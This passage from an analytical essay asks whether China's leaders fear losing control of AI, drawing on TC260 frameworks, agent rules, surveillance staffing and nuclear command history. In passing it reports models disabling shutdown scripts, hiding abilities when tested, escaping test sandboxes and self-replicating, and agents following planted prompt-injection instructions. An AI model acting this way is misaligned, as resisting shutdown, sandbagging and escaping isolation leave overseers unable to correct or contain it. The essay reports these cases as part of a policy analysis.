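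In the 2024 version, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future in which AI obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Such systems might then compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' summary of the passage. The framework also had a diplomatic purpose. TC260 explains that it wrote the document to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards.

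TC260 made the scenario more specific in 2025, saying that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then start gathering resources and seeking power. The committee also added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, TC260 said that people should keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers could build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also wanted each industry's regulators to grade AI systems by how intelligent they are, what they do and how widely people use them.

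By September 2026, TC260 had real incidents to describe. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that refused a user's instruction to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could finish their task. Other models reportedly noticed they were being tested and hid their abilities. Some broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their test scores, which sounds like the OpenAI escape of July. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to operate, interrupt and test. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and says people should watch whether this will outrun human control.

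All of this concerns controllability in the strict sense and is far more specific than anything Xi has said in public. But the drafters also call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and list other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety.

None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the 2025 framework to the voluntary guidance that American standards officials publish, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. The labelling standards deal with what AI produces, so a compulsory shutdown test would be much better evidence that the government fears disobedient AI.

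The frameworks could still be mainly for show. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) takes the English edition of the 2026 version as a sign that Beijing wanted to reach Western readers, but the earlier versions also had official English translations. Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 framework was mainly for Chinese officials and developers, partly because TC260 launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) notes that the 2026 version came out at the same annual event. So the frameworks probably show what Chinese regulators worry about, though nobody has to act on them.

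### The agent guidelines

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that these require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The full text, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates, is less demanding. It calls for developing tools to improve these abilities, in a passage about software for building agents, and sets no level that an agent must reach before it goes on sale.

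The guidelines are firmer about who decides. They distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. An office agent might leave signing a contract to its user, need permission to pay an invoice, and sort email by itself. Users must know what the agent decides on its own and have the final say over those decisions, and the agent must not go beyond what they have authorised.

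In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may work, and can use registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the three agencies rely mostly on companies to assess themselves.

These are policy instructions rather than a law, and under Chinese law a document of this kind can't create fines. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui says they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies, which get rules for trying out agents and then using them more widely. Officials in those bodies have strong career reasons to comply, while a small private developer has much less reason to.

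The regulator also puts adoption first. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names loss of control over agents' behaviour as a risk, alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. But he presents the guidelines as a way to carry out the government's plan to spread AI through the economy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) likewise describes them as part of an "accelerated push". This reasoning resembles that of the ruler in the worked example, who invested in control so that he could automate.

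Geopolitechs offers a reason Chinese regulators don't see a conflict between the two aims. Many Chinese experts think stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they argue, people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and switch it off. This plan is reasonable as long as the limits hold, but TC260's own examples from four months later include models that disabled their shutdown scripts and broke out of isolation.

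### Rules that bind, and a law that doesn't exist yet

A stricter rule followed on 6 November, when the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. Manufacturers already need the ministry's permission to connect such devices to China's telephone networks, so the ministry can keep a product off the market. Xinhua reports that the ministry will now add risk assessments and more detailed testing, and that experts must review upgrades to agents already in use before users get them. The checks cover permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks. They might also test whether an agent stops on command, but Xinhua doesn't mention this.

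Enforcement still concentrates on content and conduct online. In a 2026 campaign against the abuse of AI, Beijing's internet regulator acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and deleted 92,800 pieces of illegal information, according to another report that Xinhua carried. By October the city had registered 259 large models. These numbers show that regulators can supervise the industry closely when they want to, but none is a count of agents withdrawn for disobeying their operators.

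Companies have also made promises. People's Daily reported that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact on AI agents at the World Internet Conference in November. The pact covers trust between agents, as well as the infrastructure that connects them.

China has discussed a general AI law since at least 2023, when the State Council put a draft on its legislative plan. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The State Council mentioned accelerating a comprehensive law in its agenda for the year, and on 3 November the planning agency again promised faster work. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no unified national law on AI.

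The legislature met that same week. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption and Antarctica and amendments to 15 existing laws among the measures adopted on 6 November, but no AI law. The legislature did ratify the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose opening Xi had celebrated in Shanghai. Beijing therefore took this step in its AI diplomacy while it still had no general AI law at home.

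AI products change quickly and several ministries want a say, so slow drafting doesn't prove indifference. But the delay makes it hard to know what the law will cover. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft that Zhang and Yang helped write and that circulated among legal scholars, set out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse. A law based on it could leave out systems that nobody is misusing.

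### What China spends, and who does the research

There seems to be no public total for Chinese spending on alignment and control, but figures for building AI are easier to find. In July 2026 a spokesman for the planning agency cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan (about $560 billion) in new direct investment in the national computing network between 2026 and 2030. *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, also quotes him as saying that China's computing capacity for AI was 2.8 times its level a year earlier. These figures show where the large sums go, though they don't allow a direct comparison because computing power can also serve safety research.

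Local spending shows the same priorities. In October 2026 the city of Beijing announced ten measures to speed up the adoption of agents, with up to 30 million yuan (about $4.2 million) for qualifying projects. The measures include support for AI models that check other models, and for test ranges where engineers can attack and defend agents. But a city planning official said that Beijing would also support models that learn continuously and evolve by themselves, to keep raising the limits of their intelligence. A month earlier, TC260 had warned about self-accelerating AI. A city official doesn't set national policy, but he would have been unlikely to promote such models publicly if national leaders had told officials to fear them.

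China has serious safety researchers. Sheehan found in 2024 that university groups produced much of the technical work and leading companies relatively little, unlike in the United States. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, found that the number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI more than doubled in the year to May 2025. But paper counts are a poor measure of spending, and many of the papers deal with harmful answers rather than systems that don't follow instructions.

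Some of the research is about loss of control in the strict sense. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The models were following instructions, so the experiment showed that they could copy themselves, not that they were inclined to.

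The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of China's most productive safety research groups. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that AI safety should improve as fast as ability. In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers including hacking, deception, self-copying and AI research without human control. It set red lines for unacceptable risk and lower yellow lines as early warnings. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception or self-copying. Models have since improved so much that the results are of little use for judging the agents of 2026.

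Sheehan suggested in 2024 that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal of concern. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations that has mainly represented China in discussions abroad. The British institute employs its own testers and gets access to some companies' models before release. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for testing the most severe AI risks lagged behind the American one.

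### How Chinese developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, grades AI companies on safety. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI, while China's Alibaba got a D−. The main gap was between the top three American companies and the rest. The institute also gives credit for publishing safety policies, which Chinese companies do less often, partly because they answer to regulators rather than the public.

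A US government test addressed control more directly. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to abandon the user's task and follow the planted instructions. An operator has little control over an agent that follows instructions from any outsider. The centre had a motive to publish a result unflattering to DeepSeek, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. DeepSeek has also released newer models since the test.

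In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a UK AI Security Institute test environment, The Straits Times reported. American models had already done the same. The incident shows that Chinese developers have this problem too, but it isn't evidence that they are unusually careless. They know about the problem. Thorbecke reports that a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

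Two months later Moonshot gave up some capability for safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot was trying to limit misuse, but a model that is worse at hacking should also be slightly less able to break out of a test environment. The decision counts slightly in the company's favour, but it is weaker evidence about the government because Moonshot presented it as its own choice.

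Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested one reason Chinese companies do less. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks American companies were debating, and said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks. If Party leaders think the same way, they may sincerely want controllable AI and still put off paying for it until Chinese models have caused a disaster.

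### Where the state has held AI back

Chinese authorities forbid automation in some cases. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may consult AI's suggestions, but they remain responsible for the verdict. The rule sets a lasting limit on automating a form of state power, and it predates today's AI agents.

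In March 2026 the authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to Bloomberg. OpenClaw is the open-source agent, nicknamed "lobster", that the security minister later mentioned in his essay. It can read a user's files and messages and act on them, so an outsider who hijacked it could steal state secrets. The government was willing to give up a popular and useful product in the offices where a failure would hurt it most, as one would expect if the self-interest argument is right. But its reported concern was security, and leaks and hijacking are dangers from people rather than from an agent with its own aims.

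The limit also applied to only one product. In the May guidelines, the CAC and its partners encouraged banks to use agents to approve loans, monitor transactions and detect money laundering, as *银行智能体守牢风险底线* ("Bank Agents Hold the Line on Risk", 2026) describes. The guidelines also promote agents in government services and the courts. Beijing apparently wants agents in sensitive work once it trusts the supplier and the safeguards.

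Regulation of cars followed a similar course. In March 2025 three people died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. Within weeks the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and to get approval before sending out software upgrades for such systems. That December it let two car models drive themselves under limited conditions. In November 2026 the ministry ordered expert review of agent upgrades, which looks much like its rule for cars. In both cases officials slowed a technology down to make it acceptable, while still aiming to spread it.

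About two weeks before the agent guidelines came out, Chinese officials also blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The ban kept a valuable technology from passing to foreign owners. It did nothing to make the agent easier to control, though it can be mistaken for caution about AI.

### The AI Plus targets

These limits must be weighed against a national plan to spread AI as widely as possible. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants uptake of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also tells officials to tolerate failed experiments. Local governments have copied the targets.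 For example, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), Chongqing's five-year AI plan, repeats the 90% target.

The targets may be less reckless than they sound. The plan doesn't define uptake, and a phone with a built-in assistant might count. China could reach 90% with shopping assistants while keeping agents away from every decision that matters to the Party. The State Council also used more careful language for government work than for consumer devices. It wants AI in government to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion", while it wants to develop consumer devices "vigorously".

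Still, a numerical target changes how officials behave. A mayor's superiors can measure whether he missed the 2027 figure, but they will give him little credit for preventing a disaster by delaying an unsafe agent. The plan includes a section on security but sets no numerical safety target to balance its targets for adoption. So the prediction of slower automation fails for the economy as a whole, though it does better in a few sensitive offices.

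Beijing has also refused to slow the development of more powerful models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. He thinks it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". China might still accept a slowdown on terms it had helped to write, but Beijing hasn't proposed one.

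### Open-weight models and the fear of losing control

AI Plus also promotes open-source AI. The State Council wants universities to give students course credit for contributing to it, and wants Chinese projects to gain influence abroad. Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, this seems a strange policy for a government afraid of losing control.

According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 framework was the first authoritative Chinese text to discuss the risks of open weights. They find its remedy unsatisfying because it only asks for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. In the 2026 version, TC260 states that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers can't repair every copy.

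The policy and the fear can be compatible. An interior ministry that runs an open model on its own computers can inspect, change and switch off that model without asking a supplier, though it can't control the copies other people run. Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used an open-weight model from Z.ai to analyse the attack because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

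A ruler may also care little about copies that cause trouble abroad, because other people bear the losses. But some copies will stay in China, where criminals or opponents of the Party can use them, and an agent that escapes in another country can still attack Chinese networks.

The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders don't think today's models are capable enough to threaten them. If so, releasing the weights wins foreign users and influence at little apparent risk. The policy would then be consistent with fearing future systems, but not with believing that existing ones are already escaping human control, a claim *Qiushi* printed in November. A decision to keep the strongest Chinese models closed for safety reasons, despite losing foreign users, would be good evidence that the leadership had changed its mind.

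### How strong the evidence is

| Check | What China has done | Strength as evidence that leaders fear losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Detailed but voluntary frameworks; guidelines that promote agents while limiting them; binding checks on devices; no general AI law | Moderate for regulators, weak for the top leadership |
| Money and testing | Serious research at universities and a state laboratory; no known spending total; mostly low ratings for developers | Weak, because the figures are incomplete |
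| Restraint | Limits on AI in courts, on one agent in state offices and on upgrades; high targets for adoption; support for open weights | Moderate for caution in sensitive work; evidence against slower automation overall |

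## Checking who still carries out policing and surveillance

If the self-interest argument is right, authoritarian rulers should keep humans involved in policing and surveillance. China employs millions of people in this work, but that seems to support the prediction only weakly, because many of the jobs are older than the AI, and an officer who has to obey whatever appears on his screen isn't much of a check on it. The number of people matters less than what they are allowed to decide and why the government keeps them.

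### One alert in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police data system in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the authorities have held up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed public account of how it works. The organisation obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform and reverse-engineered it with help from a German security company. The researchers had no access to the central system, and their copy of the app dates from November 2017, so some details have probably changed.

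Suppose a household uses more electricity than usual. The alert then goes through these steps:

1. Collecting data. Machines supply the electricity readings, along with data from cameras, checkpoints and petrol stations. Officials type in much of the rest, down to residents' height and blood type.
2. Raising the alert. The platform flags the household because its consumption is above a normal level. A machine decides, but it applies a rule that people wrote. Much of the platform seems to run on simple rules of the form "if this, then that".
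3. Ordering a visit. The platform sends an official an "investigative mission" with the meter readings. Here too a machine decides.
4. Questioning the residents. The official asks about the electricity and picks an explanation from a menu, such as renovation, new appliances or farm work. A person decides whether to believe them.
5. Referring the case. The official reports back on whether the police should investigate in depth. A person decides.
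6. Detaining someone. Officials go through lists of suspects and judge whom to detain. A person gives the order, but may have little to weigh up. *From Democracies to Autocracies* finds that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined who went into detention.

Machines play a larger part at checkpoints. When a person's face, identity card or phone matches an entry on a watch list, the officer's screen can show an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest him immediately. One man told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, about a week after his release from several weeks in a detention centre. The police advised him to stay away from public places and explained that the list changed every day. The officers enforcing this restriction don't seem to have chosen it themselves.

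Officials can't easily ignore an alert, because the app records their location when they submit information and scores their performance for their superiors. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, yet police had orders to follow it without question. The officials are supervised more closely than the software is. If a disobedient AI replaced the platform, it wouldn't need to arrest anyone itself, because officers would go after whoever it listed.

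### How many people do the work

Xinjiang is an extreme case, but the rest of China also relies heavily on people for policing and surveillance. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei worked out much of the staffing, mainly from yearbooks in which local governments describe their achievements.

| Group | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformed police | about 2 million | 2024 |
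| Auxiliary police, who assist officers on contract | over 1.2 million | end of 2024 |
| Domestic secret police | 60,000 to 100,000 | 2024, estimate |
| General informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million | 2024, estimate |
| Neighbourhood grid attendants in five provinces | about 1.2 million | 2020 |

Pei gave the figures for uniformed police and informants in an interview with China Leadership Monitor. Chinascope reports the figure for auxiliary police, which comes from the Ministry of Public Security. The groups may overlap, so adding them up could count some people twice.

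China's secret police force is small for a dictatorship. Pei estimates one officer for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, while East Germany's Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165. The Party leaves most routine surveillance to ordinary police stations, neighbourhood committees and informants, most of them unpaid. A small secret police may be easier to keep loyal, which would ease the guardianship dilemma.

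Grid attendants do the most routine work. Local governments divide their territory into "grids" of about 1,000 residents, and an attendant visits homes in each one and reports problems. One township in the Ningxia region requires its attendants to visit at least ten households a week and important petitioners (people who take complaints to higher authorities) every day. In *Grid Management*, Pei counts more than a million grids nationwide but warns that many exist mostly on paper. In the city of Dazhou, only 3% of attendants were paid full-time staff, and local governments often just gave neighbourhood committee members a new title.

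These numbers don't seem to be falling as AI improves. China Change's *China’s Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023) describes a plan to station more police in villages and urban grids. Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey (2025), in *Serving the People by Controlling Them*, find that the Party is expanding its presence in neighbourhoods and private companies even though the government has less money. The police ministry also plans to turn some auxiliary officers into civil servants by 2027, and civil servants are hard to dismiss.

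### What machines have taken over

Censorship is the most automated form of control. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of this work and can delete a banned post within seconds. Companies still hire human reviewers, mainly to judge satire, coded language and posts in minority languages. The Party cares intensely about what people read, so this automation fits poorly with the idea that it keeps humans involved wherever a failure could hurt it. However, one wrongly deleted post does the Party little harm, and a reviewer can restore it.

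Minor fines are also becoming automated. A tender for part of Shanghai's Pudong district called for software that would use camera and drone footage to detect offences such as illegal parking and disorderly street selling, and then "intelligently enforce the law". It isn't clear what this meant in practice, but it may only mean issuing electronic fines, as speed cameras in Europe have long done.

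For more serious offences, software identifies suspects and officers arrest them. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and alerted officers, who arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025 the city announced that it had added a DeepSeek model to help process its data, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. These announcements are weak evidence of what the software does, because local officials want to look modern.

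Prosecutors have handed more of the judgement to software. Shanghai's "206 System", built by iFlyTek, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It can assess whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he is to society. Two academics with access to the system found that it used more than 50 variables in decisions about detention and bail, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendation without fully disclosing the data or model behind it.

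Shanghai's prosecutors also use language models that recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or seek probation when it recommends prison, must explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. The prosecutor is still involved, but agreeing takes less work and carries less risk than disagreeing. A government worried about disobedient AI would be more likely to demand an explanation when a prosecutor followed the model in a serious case.

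The Supreme People's Court's 2022 rule that AI may not replace the judge reserves the final decision for a human. But in the same document the court told all Chinese courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025 and called for ever wider use of AI in judicial work. In 2024 Shenzhen introduced a system for judges that covers 85 steps of a trial, from filing the case to producing documents. It flags doubtful issues and drafts a judgment once the judge has decided. So far it handles only civil and commercial cases, but the court wants to extend it to all types of cases.

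A judge who signs almost every draft would satisfy the rule, so we would learn more from how often judges make substantial changes than from the rule itself. Formal approval can mean little in democracies too. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Israeli analysts who had to verify targets that the Lavender system recommended in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each, checking only that the target was male.

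Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work with little supervision. The May 2026 guidelines encourage the use of agents in the courts, so machines may well be doing more of the work now.

### Too many alarms or too few

Human checking may also survive because the software makes too many mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the underlying problem the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A predictive system estimates how dangerous each person is, and the government has to choose the level of risk at which it acts. A low threshold catches more opponents but also punishes many people who have done nothing, which creates new grievances, while a high threshold misses real threats.

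The dilemma is severe because organised opponents are rare. In an invented example, a city has a million adults, and 100 of them are organising a protest that the authorities want to prevent. At the low threshold, the system flags 95 of the organisers and 2% of everyone else. At the high threshold, it flags 60 organisers and 0.1% of everyone else. A better model flags 95 organisers and 0.1% of everyone else.

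| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95 | 5 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| High threshold | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Better model | 95 | 5 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |

If the city has 200 officials who can each check five people a day, they need about 20 days to work through the alerts at the low threshold, and the protest may be over by then. The high threshold cuts this to about a day but misses 40 organisers. The authorities could skip the checks and detain everyone the system flags, but then they would lock up about 20,000 uninvolved people and give many of their relatives a new reason to protest.

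Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Some trade-off does remain at any level of accuracy, but it can become much less severe. The better model in the table flags 95% fewer uninvolved people than the low threshold does and misses no more organisers. AI could also do some of the checking. An agent might phone the Xinjiang household, ask about the electricity and compare the answer with shop records, without an official having to visit.

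Anastasopoulos and Lian's main Chinese example is the pandemic health code, a green, yellow or red signal on people's phones that determined where they could go. Errors and arbitrary restrictions angered people, protests broke out in November 2022, and the government abruptly lifted most controls. They call such swings "threshold whiplash". But the protesters were angry about lockdowns in general, and a perfectly accurate health code would still have confined them. In the best-known scandal, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, which was deliberate misuse rather than a statistical error.

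Xinjiang is also a difficult case for the theory. The authorities there accepted enormous numbers of false alarms and told officials that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Wrongful detention poses little danger to a ruler when the victims belong to a small minority that cannot hurt him. The dilemma is much more serious in Shanghai or Beijing, where he may wrongly detain the children of officials.

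Repression can make the software less accurate. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so an AI learns less about them from their data. Yang found that AI became worse at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger in crises, when people reveal what they really want. Adding more data did not easily fix the problem, though material from freer countries helped.

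Yang studied censorship, so his result may not apply to facial recognition. A face looks much the same whether or not the person is afraid. His result should matter more for software that tries to predict who will rebel. If so, a ruler's system will be least reliable when he most needs it, which gives him a good reason to keep people who can go out and see what is happening.

### Why the people are still there

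Technical limits are a large part of why people still carry out surveillance. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says that a mask or hat can defeat a facial recognition camera and that wrapping a phone in aluminium foil stops the police from tracking it. It is much harder to hide from a colleague or shopkeeper who may be an informant. Some tasks also require someone to be physically present. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target, and software can't stop a petitioner from boarding a train to Beijing.

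Grünberg and colleagues describe another task that cameras can't do, which is getting citizens to accept the Party's rules and not merely fear them. To do this, the Party's neighbourhood workers provide services, settle quarrels and spread its message while they collect information. An attendant who brings an elderly resident her medicine learns things that the resident wouldn't tell a policeman.

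People can also be cheaper than machines. Pei says high technology doesn't save money, because cameras need cleaning, repairs and upgrades. Attendants in Hebei province earned about 1,500 yuan (roughly $210) a month after deductions, and many elsewhere already had another government salary. AI can still bring savings at scale, because watching each additional person may become much cheaper even if the whole system costs more than a poor county can afford. Human labour can also be expensive. Grid workers' salaries in Beijing's Shunyi district alone came to more than 172 million yuan (about $24 million) in 2024, according to Bitter Winter.

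The Party may also value the jobs themselves. South China Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid* describes grid teams that recruit graduates and military veterans at about the local average wage. Chinese officials watch former soldiers, among other groups, as possible troublemakers, so grid teams employ some potential protesters to report on protests. Making auxiliary police officers civil servants could buy loyalty in a similar way. It would also make them more expensive, which is hard to explain if the government keeps them only because they are cheap.

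Human enforcers also give the government someone to blame. The person in charge of a grid has to be ready to take responsibility when things go wrong, and the Ningxia township penalises attendants whose poor work leads to collective petitions or protests. After the health code scandal in Henan, the authorities in the provincial capital punished five local officials. Beijing could blame the affair on the misconduct of a few people and keep the system. That would have been harder if an algorithm had made the decision, because angry depositors would have blamed whoever had approved the algorithm.

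There is little sign that rulers still use people for this work mainly because they fear losing control of AI. Beijing began its grid experiment in 2004, and the Party used informants long before that. Most police software sorts records or matches faces, and rulers don't have much reason to fear losing control of it. Where Chinese authorities have tightened control, as with the scores in Xinjiang and the explanation forms in Shanghai, they have used software to discipline officials. This suggests that they currently trust their officials less than their software. Rulers whose main danger comes from insiders might reasonably feel that way, but it makes them more likely to automate.

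### Telling the motives apart

If officials are there only to catch the software's mistakes, the number of officials per alert should fall as accuracy rises. This is a better measure than total staffing, provided that the alerts concern similar offences. In the worked example, the better model should let the city do without most of its 200 officials, but the authorities might keep all 200 and lower the threshold again to look for people who merely complain. Total staffing would then stay the same even though the city had employed the officials because of the software's technical limits.

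| Main reason for keeping people | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Technical limits | Fewer officials per alert as false alarms fall, especially in tasks where the software improves most |
| Cheap labour | Cities with high wages replace people sooner than poor counties do |
| Jobs for supporters | Hiring continues after the work has shrunk, and increases when unemployment rises |
| Someone to blame | A named official signs each decision but has little time or power to change it |
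| Fear of losing command over AI | Officials can overrule the system without penalty and practise working without it, even when it is cheaper and more accurate than they are |

A government might keep people in policing and surveillance after machines have become better at the work, either because it fears AI or because it wants to give its supporters jobs. What those people are allowed to do is better evidence of its motive than whether they are still employed. A government that feared its AI would need officers who could recognise a bad instruction and refuse it. It would punish those who approved alerts without reading them, and it would keep enough officers trained to police a city with the AI platform switched off. A government that only wanted to reward its supporters would have no reason to pay for that training.

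Comparing how the police treat different kinds of software would also help. Suppose a ministry buys a face-matching program and an AI agent that can open investigations and send out patrols, and both make equally few mistakes. If the ministry lets the program run freely but requires an officer to approve each of the agent's actions, accuracy and wages can't explain the difference. The March 2026 warning against OpenClaw in government offices restricted an agent, but officials gave data security as the reason. A police tender that required a manual override for agents, and regular drills in working without them, would be better evidence that the authorities fear the agent itself.

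## Checking who can order military force

Soldiers can remove a ruler far more quickly than a police database can, so a ruler who fears disobedient machines should be most careful about letting them use military force. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how rulers handle this kind of problem. Since the 1940s, governments have had to decide whether an officer, or even a machine, may fire these weapons without hearing from the leader.

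### Feaver's theory of nuclear command

The American political scientist Peter Feaver published the best-known theory of these decisions in 1992. Leaders want nuclear weapons to work whenever they order a launch, and never without that order. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, explains why it is hard to have both. Locks, codes and separate storage make accidents and mutinies less likely. But if a first strike kills the leader or cuts his communications, nobody may be able to release the weapons to strike back. Officers with ready weapons and permission to fire could still retaliate, but they might also fire by mistake, or because they were losing a battle.

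Assertive control requires the central leadership to authorise any use of the weapons, while delegative control lets subordinates use them on their own. Most countries are somewhere in between. Feaver predicted that leaders who distrust their officers choose assertive control, and that leaders with stable, professional armies delegate more. He also expected leaders to delegate if they fear that a fast attack would cut them off from their forces.

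A distrustful ruler with a dangerous enemy is pulled both ways. Roughly, he delegates if

(chance of being cut off) × (cost of failing to fire) > (chance of misuse) × (cost of misuse)

Suppose being cut off would harm the ruler as much as officers misusing the weapons would. In a quiet month, he puts the chance of being cut off at 0.01% and the chance of misuse at 0.1%, so he keeps control. In a crisis, the chance of being cut off rises to 2%, and he delegates. If he has just survived a coup attempt and thinks the chance of misuse is 5%, he keeps control even in the crisis. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that distrustful rulers will delegate late or not at all.

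A ruler gains nothing from revenge after his death, so delegating the authority to retaliate helps him only while he is alive, by persuading enemies that killing him wouldn't prevent retaliation.

American practice fits the theory. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan had little reason to fear a coup, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that they delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances.

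### What Soviet, Chinese and Iraqi rulers did

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Soviet leadership kept nuclear warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. According to several Western accounts, the KGB, the secret police, helped guard them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Moscow forbade its commander in Cuba to use any nuclear weapon without its approval. This was the assertive control that Feaver would expect from a party that feared its generals. But Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes that their crews could probably have fired without permission.

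By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in Europe could kill them within minutes. They built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after their deaths, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most describe something like this:

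1. Someone switched the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether its link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers went ahead, special rockets broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

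The system therefore used a machine to assess whether the leaders were dead but left the decision to fire to people. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet weapons designer, later told an American interviewer that engineers had proposed a fully automatic version and that the military leadership had rejected it. Soviet leaders apparently preferred to have an officer rather than a machine make the decision, even though they expected to be dead by then.

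Perimeter may also have helped Soviet leaders keep control while they were alive. A leader who believes that retaliation will follow his death can wait before launching when a warning might be false. But Perimeter can't have done much to deter the Americans, because Moscow kept it secret.

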